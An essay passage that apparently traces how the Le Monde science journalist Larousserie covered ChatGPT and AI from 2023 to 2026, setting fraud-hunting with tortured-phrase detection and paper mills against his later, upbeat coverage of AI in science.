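Larousserie's earliest known comment on ChatGPT is in an August 2023 profile for Le Monde (2023) of Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who hunts for fraudulent research papers. One sign of fraud is the "tortured phrase", an odd synonym that plagiarists use to fool detection software, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. By early July 2023, Cabanac's software had flagged more than 14,300 papers. Larousserie mentions "the ChatGPT craze" in passing and writes that large language models are showing their full potential for harm.

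Larousserie also wrote the companion piece of February 2025 alone, and it too is about AI in science, so it makes the fairest comparison available with the 2023 piece. Its tone is very different. He lists advances in weather forecasting, medicine and the deciphering of ancient scrolls, and closes with the physicist Lenka Zdeborova explaining that she uses ChatGPT every day to answer questions, write summaries and correct her letters. He doesn't mention fraud, though eighteen months earlier he had presented the text generator as a tool for cheats.

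The difference in framing is real, but the assignments explain it at least as well as a change of mind would. One piece was a portrait of a fraud hunter and the other a sidebar about progress, so each naturally dwelt on its subject. The joint survey, which includes doubts about "reasoning" and long passages from critics, falls between the two. It also resembles French coverage more generally. Tsimpoukis, in *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, found that technology companies and the government influenced how the French press presented AI between 2012 and 2022, but that dissenting voices also appeared.

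His 2023 warning has held up. CNRS's *When AI threatens the very foundations of scientific knowledge* quotes Cabanac comparing knowledge to a wall that each retracted paper weakens. Larousserie returned to the subject in 2026 with an article on how fraud in scientific publishing is becoming common. An essay on peer review in La Vie des idées (2026) cites his article while describing paper mills, businesses that sell authorship or ready-made articles, some written by AI. The citation doesn't show what Larousserie wrote about language models.

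No article by Larousserie on the mathematical results of autumn 2026 has turned up, though his coverage of them would be the best test of whether his view of the models has changed. Le Monde's science pages had covered AI in mathematics by January 2024, but IRIF (2024), a Paris computer science laboratory, links to the article without naming its author. His colleague Morgane Tual wrote the paper's coverage of existential risk in September 2026, so it can't show how his own framing developed.
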